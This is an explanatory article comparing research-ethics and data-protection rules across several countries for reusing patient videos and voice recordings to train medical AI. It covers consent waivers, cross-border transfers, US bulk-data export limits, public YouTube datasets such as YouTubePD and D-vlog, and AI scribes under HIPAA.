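Canada's rules are in the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, which federal research funders require the institutions they support to follow. Australia combines a National Statement on research ethics with guidelines under its Privacy Act. India relies on the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) guidelines from 2017 and the ten principles for AI in health that the ICMR added in 2023, and it is phasing in a data protection act. China issued new measures on ethics review in 2023, which apply alongside its Personal Information Protection Law. South Korea and South Africa each have one law that covers research ethics and another on privacy.

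The Canadian and Indian ethics texts remain current. The Panel on Research Ethics listed new guidance on research during emergencies in May 2026 but no new edition of the Canadian text. The ICMR Bioethics Unit still lists India's 2017 guidelines, with supplements up to 2025. Iyengar and Mathur (2025), in *2024 Revision of Declaration of Helsinki*, found that the Indian guidelines fit the new declaration well, especially on vulnerable groups and ethics review.

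The table covers secondary use of health records in research:

| System | Does it need ethics review? | Do de-identified data escape review? | When can researchers go without consent? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Only data that never had identifiers | Six conditions, including that asking is impossible or impracticable | Funders and institutions; privacy commissioners |
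| Australia | Yes, unless exempt | Often, if risk is low and researchers promise not to re-identify anyone | Low risk, asking is impracticable, and no likely reason to expect refusal | Institutions and the main research funder; the privacy regulator |
| India | Yes, or a formal exemption | Usually quicker review instead of none | Minimal risk, for example when patients cannot be contacted | The Department of Health Research registers committees; a new Data Protection Board |
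| China | Yes, unless exempt | Anonymised data can, if no sensitive information or commercial interest is involved | Rarely for identifiable data: the privacy law has no general research exception | Health authorities; the Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea | Yes, unless exempt | Pseudonymised data often can | For pseudonymised data, or when asking is impracticable, risk is very low and nothing suggests refusal | The health ministry; the privacy commission |
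| South Africa | Yes | Only anonymous data | Research in the public interest, or when asking is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The national research ethics council; the Information Regulator |
| United States | Often not, under exemption 4 | Generally yes | Minimal risk, and the study is impracticable without a waiver | Federal agencies, mainly HHS |
| European Union | Depends on the country | Depends on the country; the GDPR still covers most pseudonymised data | When EU or national law provides another ground | National data protection authorities |
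| United Kingdom | Yes, if researchers can identify patients | Generally yes | With section 251 support in England and Wales | The HRA; the data protection regulator |

### Removing names may not remove the need for review

Removing the names from a clinic's wrist-sensor readings may put a study outside the Common Rule in the United States, but a Canadian clinic would still have to send the study to a research ethics board. Under the Panel on Research Ethics' policy, review is unnecessary only for "anonymous" information, which never had identifiers, such as an unsigned survey. Research on coded or anonymised data needs the board's approval, but it doesn't need consent if the researcher convinces the board that nobody is identifiable in practice. A coded file can pass this test for a team without the key but fail it for a team that has the key.

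Island Health's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a guide from a health authority in British Columbia, treats photographs and video as identifiable. To use the 5,000 clinic films without consent, a Canadian team would therefore have to meet all six of the Panel's conditions:

- The study needs identifiable information.
- Going without consent is unlikely to harm the patients' welfare.
- The team will protect their privacy.
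- The team will respect any preferences the patients are known to have expressed.
- Asking them is impossible or impracticable.
- The team has any other permission it needs.

Here "impracticable" means hardship serious enough to jeopardise the research. The Panel's examples are very large groups and people who are scattered, hard to trace or probably dead. As under the American rules, the case for impracticability is strongest for patients the hospital cannot find. If the information is especially sensitive, the board may also ask the team to discuss the study with people who understand the patients' position. Their views inform the board but do not count as consent on anyone's behalf.

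The Canadian policy does not require review of quality improvement projects, but Island Health advises against using that label for most AI projects. It reserves the label for work with known benefits and risks, and says that few AI systems in health care meet that test.

Indian institutions also review research on data that others would exempt. According to ICMR's *Ethical Requirements for Systematic Review & Meta-Analysis Proposals* (2024), the 2017 guidelines required all research to go to an ethics committee for review or exemption, even studies that only pool published results. MGMCRI's *Waiver of Written/Verbal Informed Consent* (2020), a medical college's procedure, gives a retrospective study of case records as an example of minimal risk. AIIMS Raipur's *Waiver of Consent and Undertaking*, a public hospital's form, has researchers declare that the data are irreversibly anonymised,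 which is almost impossible for video of a face.

DGHS, the technical arm of India's health ministry, describes patients as the owners of their samples and data, and hospitals as custodians, in its text on leftover samples. It permits a waiver of consent once the samples are irreversibly de-identified, because the hospital then has no way to find the donors. That reason does not apply to a clinic film kept in a named record.

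### Would the patients have refused?

In most systems, whether consent can be waived depends partly on whether seeking it is practicable. An Australian board can waive consent only if there is also no known or likely reason to think that participants would have refused, and South Korean law has a similar condition.

A quarter of the patients approached at the Mayo Clinic declined to be filmed. If a similar share of local patients declined, an Australian board could treat that as a reason to refuse a consent waiver, so the rule gives researchers a reason not to find out how many would decline. Boards could remove this incentive by requiring a small survey of current patients.

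Under Canada's condition on known preferences, a clinic must leave out the films of any patient who has said she does not want them used in research, whichever form she said it on. The American bar on waiving consent is narrower, because it applies only to people who refused the Common Rule's official broad consent.

In China, research on anonymised data can be exempt from ethics review, but not when commercial interests are involved, so the hospital's plans to sell its model could make review necessary. The team would generally need each patient's separate consent to use identifiable films. A team that wants Chinese recordings should therefore plan to get consent when filming new patients rather than rely on an archive.

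South Korea takes nearly the opposite approach to coded data. Researchers, including those at companies, may use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, but only a designated agency may link datasets from different organisations. The Parkinson's team could readily use wrist-sensor readings this way, but not films of faces.

### Rules on sending recordings abroad

Permission to use a recording does not include permission to send it abroad. The GDPR allows a transfer outside the EU if the European Commission has recognised the destination's protection as adequate, or if the parties adopt safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, and check that local law will not undermine them. The arrangement with the United States covers only organisations that have signed up to it, which many universities and non-profit hospitals cannot do. Explicit consent can justify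 an occasional transfer, but a repository that regularly sends out recordings needs a stronger legal basis. The UK has its own contract, and its test is whether protection at the destination would be materially lower than in the UK.

China requires an official security assessment before an organisation exports sensitive information about 10,000 or more people in a year. For fewer people, the organisation generally needs a filed standard contract or a certificate. The 5,000 clinic films would fall below the 10,000-person threshold. If the hospital relied on consent to use the films, it would also need separate consent to export them.

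India's act is less strict and allows data exports unless the government restricts the destination. It also exempts research that follows set standards and leads to no decision about a particular person. The rules that detail these standards appeared in November 2025, and most of the act's duties are due to begin in May 2027. A multi-year study that starts filming now should plan for those duties.

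WHO notes that countries with a data protection law may still have no law on cross-border transfers, so research data can leave the country without an agreement. A careful team would then write limits on transfers into its own contract.

### Filmed in India, labelled in Kenya, trained in the US and hosted in the EU

Suppose the American hospital finds that its model works badly on Indian patients. A hospital in Chennai agrees to film 1,000 people with Parkinson's disease. A company in Nairobi labels the films, the American hospital trains a new model, and a repository in the Netherlands offers the films to approved researchers.

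**India.** The Chennai hospital's ethics committee must review the study before filming. Any institution that plans health research must have an ethics committee that follows the national guidelines, and the Department of Health Research registers these committees (ICMR, 2019). A study with foreign partners or funding generally also needs clearance from a health ministry screening committee, so the team should not book its film crew based on American approval alone.

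Even if US federal funding brings the study under the Common Rule, that rule does not displace foreign laws that give participants more protection. If an American office decided that the filming was exempt, the Chennai committee would still have to review it. WHO notes that the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki also calls for approval by committees in both the sponsoring and the host country.

Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act covers organisations that process personal data in Kenya, including data about foreigners, so the labelling company would have to protect the Indian patients' films. Sending sensitive data out of Kenya requires the patients' consent and proof of safeguards. The team could avoid most transfers by letting labellers watch the films on a remote server with downloads switched off and enter scores under a random code.

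WHO wants researchers to tell the ethics board if they use labellers, and to check how the company supplying them treats its staff, wherever the staff live. The Chennai committee would not normally ask about working conditions in Nairobi, so the American hospital should cover those conditions in the contract.

If the Dutch repository decides who may use the films, it is a controller under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It needs a legal basis and an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, even though no patient has ever been to Europe, and the patients gain rights against it. A Dutch cloud company that only stores files on the American hospital's instructions has fewer duties.

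Hosting in Europe can also make it harder for the Chennai hospital to get its patients' films back. India has no adequacy decision from the European Commission, so the repository would probably need standard contractual clauses to send the films there. The simplest precaution is for the hospital to keep a full copy.

The rules of all four places apply together, and on each point the team has to follow the strictest. In practice, this means one consent form that satisfies them all. Island Health recommends that consent forms name the country where an AI tool will hold the data, so that people can judge which privacy laws may apply. The Chennai form could say: "A company in Kenya will watch your film and score your movements. A hospital in the United States will use it to train software. A library in the Netherlands will keep a copy and lend it to researchers it approves." It should also name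 one person in Chennai who will pass on a request to withdraw, so that patients do not have to write to three foreign organisations.

In Canada, each institution's board reviews the whole project unless the institutions have an agreement or use an approved single-review model, according to the Panel on Research Ethics' *Multi-Jurisdictional Research*. Without such an arrangement, a Toronto hospital that joined to contribute 50 films would add another full review, and its board could question the labelling in Nairobi. The extra review is slow, but it may be the only one in which someone looks at every step.

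### American limits on bulk data

The United States now restricts data exports as well, on national security grounds. Under 28 CFR part 202, in force since April 2025, Americans may not sell or license large sets of sensitive data to people or organisations tied to six countries, and face limits on hiring or contracting with them. Georgia Tech's guidance for its researchers lists the six as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers data about "US persons", including citizens anywhere and anyone in the country. It covers anonymised and encrypted data too, so de-identifying data under HIPAA does not exempt it.

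The rule does not cover the 1,000 Chennai films, except any that show an American. The position changes if the hospital adds films of its own patients to the Dutch collection. The 200 volunteers and 5,000 clinic patients total 5,200 people, which is below the threshold of 10,000 for health data. But the threshold for biometric identifiers is 1,000 people, and the lowest applicable threshold governs a mixed dataset.

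As in the NIH draft, biometric identifiers count toward the threshold only when someone has enrolled them in a recognition system, and the templates the system creates count too. Testing films with face-matching software is good practice, but it could therefore push a hospital's dataset over the threshold. The hospital should run the test on a separate copy and keep the templates out of anything it shares. Splitting a transfer does not avoid the threshold, because the count covers the preceding 12 months and adds up transactions with the same recipient, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

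Payment also affects whether sharing data counts as "data brokerage". The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) gives the example of an American researcher who exchanges bulk genetic data with a co-author in one of the six countries while they write a paper. This is not data brokerage because no payment is involved. It would be if a university in that country gave the American a grant that directed the sharing of such data.

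Kenya and the Netherlands are not on the list, but the hospital still has to check its partners:

- **Nairobi:** A labelling contract is a vendor agreement, which the definition of data brokerage leaves out. But if a Chinese company owns half of the labelling firm, the rule treats the firm as Chinese, and the contract becomes subject to restrictions.
- **The Netherlands:** If the repository pays for the American films, the hospital's contract must bar it from selling or licensing them on to the six countries, as CustomsMobile's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions* sets out. Georgia Tech tells its staff that the university must report a suspected breach within 14 days.
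- **Visiting staff:** A doctoral student from Shanghai may work on the films while in the United States but, in Georgia Tech's reading, loses that access on leaving, even for a conference in a third country.

Fines can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a deliberate violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

Federal funding brings a study under the Common Rule but exempts activities directly related to the funded research from much of part 202, according to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*. NIH separately bars institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access repositories, even when the exemption applies. A privately funded start-up may fall outside the Common Rule but face all of part 202. While the rule was still a proposal, COGR objected in its *Response to DOJ NPRM* that research with neither federal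 funding nor a clinical purpose had no exemption. The final rule does not exempt research data without federal funding, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*.

### Moving a study to where review is weaker

Export rules and dual approvals are meant partly to stop what WHO calls "ethics dumping", in which researchers do abroad what a committee at home would forbid. It can be deliberate, but WHO also blames ignorance of local conditions, cultural insensitivity and unequal power. A partner that needs the money may accept a method it dislikes, and its name on the application can reassure a committee that might otherwise object.

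WHO describes a related worry as "health data colonialism", in which outsiders take data from poorer countries without proper regard for consent, privacy or the community's interests. Machine learning makes this more tempting because models need varied data. A company can present a weak consent process as a way to include people whom earlier datasets left out. WHO agrees that these people were left out but does not accept this as an excuse for weak consent. It does not estimate how often either practice occurs in AI research, so the argument rests on incentives.

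A useful test for the Chennai films is whether the American hospital would film its own patients on the same terms. The hospital would fail if it went to India because a quarter of its patients at home refused, or because its own board would never approve an open release. It would pass if the model needs Indian patients and the consent form is as frank as the American one. WHO's ethics committee has sometimes reserved locally collected data for researchers in the country for a period before outsiders may use them. The Chennai team could ask for a year, which is enough time to publish first, though the American hospital would have to wait for its model.

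### When a community controls the data

Research on a group can raise questions that individual consent does not settle. The Havasupai case showed that research on samples can harm a tribe, and several Indigenous peoples have set their own terms for data. First Nations in Canada use four principles called OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. Māori principles in New Zealand include collective benefit, accountability to the people who provide the data, and recognition that the group's rights will sometimes prevail over an individual's.

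The CARE principles, which an international network of Indigenous data experts published in 2019, have a wider reach. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The network wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR requirement without benefiting the people in it. Under CARE, their community would help decide whether to release the data, on what conditions and for whose benefit.

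CARE is not law, but Canada has made part of it a research requirement. The Panel on Research Ethics' *Is Research Ethics Board (REB) review required?* states that researchers must engage the First Nations, Inuit or Métis communities the data come from before secondary use begins. The duty applies when information identifies the community, even if it does not identify the person. Suppose a clinic has 40 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease speaking Cree. Even if software disguised every voice, the language would still reveal the community. The team would have to engage the community before reusing the recordings, and should do so before designing the model, while the community's answer can still change the plan.

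In New Zealand's health service, a national group reviews requests to use public health data for AI. Its checklist similarly includes Māori and consumer perspectives, alongside technical and legal ones. Another model is the data cooperative, whose members store their data together and jointly decide how others may use it.

WHO doubts that such arrangements would work everywhere. It is often unclear who may speak for a group, particularly in a city where patients come from many groups. A member may also want to share her film when the community's representatives have refused. Researchers can respect both by asking for the individual's consent and the community's agreement, but they will lose some willing participants.

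### Who loses when data cannot leave

Strict export rules can harm researchers in the countries that adopt them. Most of the money, computing power and expertise for medical AI is in North America, Europe and East Asia. If Chennai's films could not leave India and the hospital had no computers to train models on, the likely result is a model not trained or tested on Indian patients. Local doctors would also have less to offer foreign collaborators.

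Restrictions by richer countries shut people out more directly. UIC notes that the American rule has no educational exemption, so a student living in Cuba or Venezuela cannot use data it covers. The rule does not depend on individual risk, so it also applies to a Cuban neurologist building a Parkinson's test for local clinics, who poses little obvious threat to American security. Controlled access can also exclude people, though less severely, because a small hospital may have no legal office to sign the contract and no internet connection fast enough to work on a remote server.

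A ban on exporting raw films is easier to defend than a ban on exporting everything made from them. The American hospital could send its training software to Chennai, run it there and bring back only the updated model, after checking that the model does not reveal patients. The American hospital would have to pay for the machines. WHO suggests that funders require equipment budgets for partner-led work, and that poorer institutions get remote access to AI tools and cheaper subscriptions in the meantime. The Chennai hospital would then keep the films, the equipment and a copy of the model, and could start its next study without waiting for a foreign partner.

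## Does public availability remove the need for review or consent?

Nobody signed a consent form for the 1,000 YouTube videos in the Parkinson's study, and the team might think none is needed because anyone can watch them. But a recording may be called "public" because the patient posted it herself, as with a video diary about living with a tremor, or because researchers put it online for other teams to download. The patient chose her own audience in the first case but relied on researchers to choose it in the second.

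### American rules for public posts

Under the Common Rule, a person in a video that a researcher just watches is a human subject only if the video contains identifiable private information. The clinic films are private, but someone who makes a video diary public can't reasonably expect it to go unwatched, so she is not a human subject even if her face is clearly visible. If a review board disagreed, exemption 4 would still exempt research using identifiable information from public sources. HIPAA does not apply to what patients post about themselves.

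The position changes if a researcher messages her to ask when the tremor began, because that contact makes her a human subject.

In its July 2022 advice, posted by HHS, SACHRP warned against assuming that the traditional meanings of "private" and "public" hold online, where people must share once-private information in order to take part. It also asked whether software that infers private facts lets researchers study "virtual subjects" without following the regulations. Suppose a model detects early Parkinson's disease in a woman's public cooking videos. She has not disclosed the disease and may not know she has it. The definition of a human subject includes people about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, but it is unclear whether a model's inference from a public video counts.

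### "Manifestly made public" under the GDPR

In the EU, a video of an identifiable living person remains personal data after she posts it. A research team that uses it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and, because the video reveals an illness, an exception to the ban on using health data. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", the person the data describe.

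The EDPB draft allows this exception only if researchers establish that the person intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to make the information available to everyone. For social media posts, they should check the platform's settings to confirm that posts were public only if the user chose that. The Parkinson's team would need to know YouTube's settings when each video was uploaded, which could be hard to find out for a video from 2012.

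Making one fact about one's health public also does not make the others public. For this, the EDPB relies on a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice in Max Schrems's case against Meta, Facebook's owner. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation, obtained elsewhere, for personalised advertising. By the same reasoning, a man who discusses his Parkinson's diagnosis on camera has made the diagnosis public, but not any depression that software might detect in his voice.

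The exception lifts only the GDPR's ban on processing health data, so the other duties remain. In one of the EDPB's examples, a psychology institute studies health information in young adults' public profiles. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground under Article 6 and pseudonymises the data before adding them to the dataset. It also tells people about the study through the platform and lets them object.

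### Public posts in other countries

| Country | Ethics review | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Usually by a university's own committee, since NHS review mainly covers people recruited through the NHS | The same exception as in the EU |
| Canada | Not needed if people in the material have no reasonable expectation of privacy; needed if linking public sources creates new identifiable information | The federal law for businesses has a short list of public sources, which regulators say does not include social media |
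| India | Needed for health datasets, though committees may exempt some low-risk studies | Does not apply to data that people made public themselves |
| China | Not needed for lawfully public data, unless the study involves sensitive information or commercial interests | Allows reasonable use unless the person objects, but requires consent if the effect on the person is major |

Canada's test depends on how much privacy posters expect, so being able to open a page does not by itself remove the need for review. An open video diary probably needs no review, but a film posted to a self-help group with restricted membership probably does, because members expect more privacy there.

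India's data protection act gives a blogger who posts personal data on social media as an example of someone outside its protection. But according to WHO, the Indian Council of Medical Research's guidelines still call for an ethics committee to review studies that use health datasets or gather digital data. A study of video diaries could therefore fall outside the privacy law and still need a committee's approval. In China, a Parkinson's diagnosis is sensitive information, so China's exemption from review would not apply.

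CIOMS asks for more than most of these laws. According to the commentary on its Guideline 22, researchers who collect data from public websites without contacting anyone should at least get the site owner's permission, post a notice of the research and comply with the site's terms. Guideline 23, as WHO summarises it, lets some studies of public data skip review if the researchers anonymise or code anything that could identify people, a condition that a film of a face does not meet.

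### Videos that someone else posted

If a daughter uploads a film of her father's tremor, the GDPR does not treat him as having made it public. The EDPB says the exception for data people make public themselves would not apply to a photo published by a friend or relative, but can apply to a video blogger's own post. India's exemption also depends on whether the person made the data public. In the US, exemption 4 requires only that the information be publicly available, so the father's wishes make little legal difference.

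Parents can make many decisions for a child, but posting a video of the child does not mean they have agreed to research. Parents often share such videos for other reasons. Ahmed, Sakib and Dey, in *Understanding the Impact of YouTube Videos on Parents of Children*, describe YouTubers who make videos about developmental delay to help other parents and carers. For research, CIOMS calls for a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, or assent, as far as the child is able to give it. Researchers must generally respect a child's refusal.

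CIOMS also wants researchers to ask participants for consent when they reach adulthood during a study. A child who was five in a 2013 dataset is now about 18. A public dataset has no end date, so one could reasonably expect its creators to ask, but they may not know the child's name.

A paid carer usually has no authority to publish a film of a patient. A hospital may have obtained an authorization before it posted a patient's story, but the form probably mentions publicity or education rather than AI. The Parkinson's team should ask the hospital what the patient signed.

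### Sites that forbid copying

YouTube's terms of service prohibit downloading videos without permission. They also prohibit collecting identifying information, such as faces, unless the person agrees. The Common Rule's approval criteria don't require compliance with these terms, so a review board could approve a study that violates them.

EU copyright law lets universities copy material for data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a website's contract can't take that right away. The right covers only copyright, though, so universities still need a legal basis under the GDPR to process personal data. In the US, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the main computer-hacking law. A lower court later found that the company that scraped them had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

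Breaking a site's terms is more serious when patients relied on them. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a site where patients compare their illnesses, caught the media-research company Nielsen copying messages from a members' forum about mood. Those members had signed up to talk to one another. For the Parkinson's videos, the team could avoid the problem by asking each person to send the original file, which would get them a better recording and let them ask for consent at the same time.

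### Three datasets built from online videos

The closest real counterpart to the hospital's collection is *YouTubePD*, a Parkinson's dataset from the University of Illinois. Zhou, Li and colleagues took 283 clips of about ten seconds each from YouTube interviews with public figures. Sixteen of the people had announced that they had Parkinson's disease. They appear in 65 clips from after the announcement and 68 from several years before their diagnosis. The other 150 clips show people without the disease. A clinician rated the severity of the disease in each clip and marked the parts of the face that showed it.

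The *YouTubePD* supplement covers ethics more fully than the papers on the other two datasets. The researchers consulted their university's ethics office and legal department, sent the public figures a consent form, and removed anyone who refused. They do not report how many agreed or how many never replied. They argue that these people had chosen to discuss their illness on camera, so sharing the clips with annotations would not increase the risk of misuse.

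That argument is good for the diagnosis but weaker for the severity ratings, which the speakers never announced, and for the 68 earlier clips, in which they were not discussing Parkinson's. Zhou and colleagues also use the dataset to generate pictures of how a healthy face might look with the disease. A person who spoke openly about an illness might still object to that use.

For *D-vlog*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022) searched YouTube for phrases such as "my depression diary" and downloaded 4,000 videos. Four college students watched them and labelled a speaker as depressed if the video described current symptoms. The final dataset has about 160 hours of video from 816 speakers, and 555 of its 961 videos carry the depression label. Most of the speakers were not celebrities, and depression is harder to disclose publicly than Parkinson's.

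Yoon and colleagues cite a university ethics approval number and say that they followed the board's anonymisation process. They do not mention contacting the speakers when they describe the data collection. They released measurements rather than the videos, with 25 features of the sound and 68 points on the face for each second, and they conclude that nobody can identify individuals from these. But the original videos were on a public website, and the measuring software is freely available. Someone could run it on depression vlogs from the same 13 months and look for identical numbers. A match would identify the speaker far more reliably than the voice matching described earlier, because both sets of measurements would come from the same recording.

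The third dataset, SSBD, contains 75 videos of children, each about 90 seconds long, that parents and carers had posted on public websites. Rajagopalan, Dhall and Goecke (2013) describe it in *Self-Stimulatory Behaviours in the Wild for Autism Diagnosis*. They group the videos by arm flapping, head banging and spinning, repetitive movements that clinicians look for when diagnosing autism. The published abstract gives no ethics basis for collecting the videos.

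Lokegaonkar, Jaisankar and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours*, added 35 videos that they found with searches such as "Headbanging autism actions in children". Medical experts at an autism centre in Bengaluru labelled them. The paper covers the searches, labels and licences, but its description of the dataset does not mention asking the parents. It also includes images of children from the collection. The children could not have posted the films themselves, and their families had less say than the public figures in YouTubePD. In a related case, journals retracted studies that used scraped photographs of autistic children's faces.

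*Towards Safe Self-Stimulatory Behaviors in Autistic Children* (2025) cites identity protection as an obstacle to filming a new dataset, then turns to existing datasets. This is a poor reason to prefer older videos, because the identities of the children in them also need protection.

### Does posting amount to permission?

The first argument for treating a post as permission is that doing so respects the poster. An adult who publishes a film knows that strangers will watch it and may want them to learn from it. Journalists can discuss the film without asking, so it seems odd to hold a university to a stricter standard. Asking everyone may also be impossible in a study of a million posts, and leaving out people who don't reply could distort the results.

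The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. Her later work describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of sharing. A patient may tell a doctor about depression without expecting the doctor to tell an employer, which would change both the recipient and the terms.

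A person who posts a depression vlog is speaking to viewers who may be going through something similar, and can delete the video. In D-vlog, college students label the video and researchers send measurements from it to software developers, who keep them even if the speaker deletes the original. Yoon and colleagues hope the work will help screen social media users for depression. Some vloggers would welcome earlier help for other people, while some would be alarmed that their diary had been used to train a tool to detect depression in people who had not disclosed it.

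Under Nissenbaum's test, a flow of information that departs from the usual expectations may still be justified if it serves the values of the setting better. The main objection to the test is that people disagree about what those expectations are, and a researcher can easily describe them to suit the project. Surveys can help establish what people expect.

Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their views varied with who was doing the research and what it was about. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, found that about four in five users expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts, and about nine in ten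 wanted anonymity.

Those answers are about short pieces of text, so they are an imperfect guide to health videos. People who film their illness have more to lose from being identified, but many post to reach as many viewers as possible. The surveys still undermine the claim that users agree to research by posting, since people can't agree to something they don't know happens. The case for asking for consent is strongest when researchers publish a face or attach a medical label to it, and weakest when they only count how many videos mention a symptom.

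### Sorting the 1,000 videos

An American board might decide that none of the hospital's YouTube videos needs review. The team should still sort them by uploader, because one rule for all 1,000 would treat a patient's own diary like a film that a stranger copied. Suppose the sorting gives these numbers:

| Who posted the video | Videos | Could the EU exception apply? | Sensible course |
|---|---|---|---|
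| The person in it | 700 | Yes, for the diagnosis, if the person chose to post publicly | Tell the person, and leave the film out after any objection |
| A relative or carer | 200 | No | Ask the person in the film, or drop it |
| A hospital or charity | 60 | Only if the patient clearly intended to make it public | Find out what the patient signed, then ask the patient |
| A stranger who copied it | 40 | Not on the strength of that copy | Find the original, or drop it |

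Writing to all 1,000 people would take about 333 hours, or eight weeks of work, at the 20 minutes per person assumed earlier for contacting clinic patients. A hospital that can film 200 volunteers can probably spare the time. If 400 people agreed, the team could use their videos with explicit consent.

The team could also consider using self-posted videos from people who did not reply, but only to train its own model and only after giving them a fair chance to object. If a daughter uploaded a film of her father, her silence should not count as his agreement. The team should also ask a neurologist to check the diagnoses, since someone who says "I have Parkinson's" on YouTube may not have it.

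The hospital could release links and time codes instead of copies of the videos. If a person deletes a video, later teams cannot download it from YouTube. But a list of links labelled "Parkinson's disease" is health information about identifiable people, and publishing it would create a searchable register of them, so the hospital should give the list only to approved researchers.

### Reusing a dataset that researchers put online

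In the US, a later team that downloads an open dataset will often need no ethics review, because the data are publicly available or the team can't readily identify anyone. The ethics board that approved the original study did not assess the new one. The participants' consent covers the uses described to them. A consent form that mentioned "research on walking" gives little support for a project on detecting depression from the same videos, even if the download page allows it.

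A copyright licence does not replace review or consent. Zhou and colleagues released YouTubePD under CC0, a legal tool creators use to give up their own rights in a work. They could not give up the rights of the people in the clips or of whoever filmed the interviews.

Under the GDPR, a team that reuses a published dataset is normally a controller with its own duties. It generally can't rely on the exception for data that people made public themselves, because researchers published the dataset. A volunteer who ticked "yes" to having her recording on a public website comes closer to meeting the EDPB's test, since she made a clear choice. The team would still need to see the wording of the form, and should not assume that her choice covered information she had not disclosed.

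The number of teams relying on the original decisions can grow quickly. *MDD-Net* (2025) reused D-vlog to develop another depression detector. *Label-Free Parkinson's Disease Screening from Face and Voice through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used 157 YouTubePD test videos, 20 of which showed Parkinson's disease. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) combined 2,375 scans from five public collections to test 24 AI models. They describe all the scans as CT, although one collection, BraTS, consists of MRI scans. Such mistakes are easy to make when a team works far from the patients and the original records.

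Trinh and colleagues also tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4. A team that wants to do the same must check whether each collection's terms allow it to send scans to an outside company. Before starting, it should also find out:

- how the first researchers obtained the recordings, and what they told participants about reuse
- whether the licence or data use agreement allows the new purpose, including commercial work
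- whether the new labels, or links to other data, would reveal something participants did not disclose
- whether its own institution or country requires review even though the data are public
- whether anyone has withdrawn since the version it plans to use.

The team must also check whether the data suit the question. *Interpretable Temporal Facial-Region Motion Analysis for In-the-Wild Parkinson's Disease Video Classification* (2026) cautions that YouTubePD's videos are not standardised clinical examinations. Fifteen of the dataset's 16 people with Parkinson's are men. Zhou and colleagues also divided the clips at random for their main tests, so some people almost certainly appear in both training and testing. A model could then score well by recognising a face instead of the disease. Yoon and colleagues avoided much of this risk by keeping each YouTube channel in only one part of their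 data.

Clinical recordings can also be made public without showing patients' faces. In *Care-PD*, Adeli, Klabučar and colleagues (2025) released anonymised walking data from several clinical sites as three-dimensional body models instead of the original films. The Parkinson's study might be able to use this collection instead of YouTube videos for its walking part. The team would still have to read the terms for each site's data, since patients at different clinics may have agreed to different things.

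## What protects patients when recordings train a product outside research?

Ruth also sees her neurologist for ordinary appointments. Suppose the clinic uses an AI scribe, software that records the consultation and drafts the medical note. Her voice then goes to a company's servers at every visit, and the company could use it to train the same kind of speech model that a university might need ethics review to train. Because the clinic is providing care and the company is building a product, an ethics board will probably never review the project. Ruth's protection comes from HIPAA, the clinic's contract with the company, and laws on recording, privacy and consumer protection.

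### Where research ends

The Common Rule's definition of research does not cover Ruth's care or most quality improvement, in which a hospital measures its own work to improve it. In SACHRP's view, developing a tool for other patients usually does meet the definition, but the rule seldom binds a privately funded company.

Whether an ethics board must review work on patient recordings can depend on the work's purpose, even when the risk to patients is much the same. Hogan Lovells' *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, a law firm's briefing, describes hospitals and nursing homes that install cameras and microphones to detect falls. The recordings can show patients undressed or in the bath, and the technology companies may want to use them to train the software that alerts staff. A hospital's engineers are doing quality improvement if they tune the alarm for their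 own wards, but a board may have to review the same work if they design it as a study for a journal.

Clinical studies of medical devices normally need ethics review even when a company pays for them, but this rarely protects patients recorded by AI scribes. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies* (Gerke and Simon, 2025), two legal scholars conclude that such tools are unlikely to count as devices as long as they only transcribe. They also think ordinary informed consent law, which covers treatments and procedures, probably doesn't require doctors to mention a scribe.

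### Operations, vendors and the vendor's own model

HIPAA lets a hospital use patients' information without their authorization for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Operations include quality assessment, staff training and general administration. Studies count as operations only if producing generalizable knowledge is not their main purpose. The hospital must also use no more information than the job needs.

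Gerke and Simon note that a scribe company is probably the hospital's business associate under HIPAA, because it handles patients' information on the hospital's behalf. It may use the information only as its contract or the law allows, and HHS can penalise it directly for going further. The contract may not permit a use that HIPAA would forbid the hospital itself, with two exceptions. It may let the company combine data from several hospitals to support those hospitals' own operations, and use information for the company's own "proper management and administration".

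Companies can argue that improving their software counts as managing the business under HIPAA. That interpretation seems too broad when the company sells the improved model to other customers, since almost any commercial use would then qualify. No HIPAA provision mentions AI training, so a cautious hospital would not rely on this argument.

| Use of Ruth's recording | Does HIPAA require her authorization? | Would an ethics board usually see it? |
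|---|---|---|
| The scribe drafts her note | No | No |
| The hospital checks the scribe's notes for errors | No, this is operations | No |
| The company corrects how the software spells this hospital's drug names | Probably not, as a service to the hospital | No |
| The company trains a general model on identifiable recordings | Probably, unless "management and administration" covers it | No, if the company is privately funded |
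| The company removes identifiers, then trains a general model | No, if the contract lets it remove them | No |
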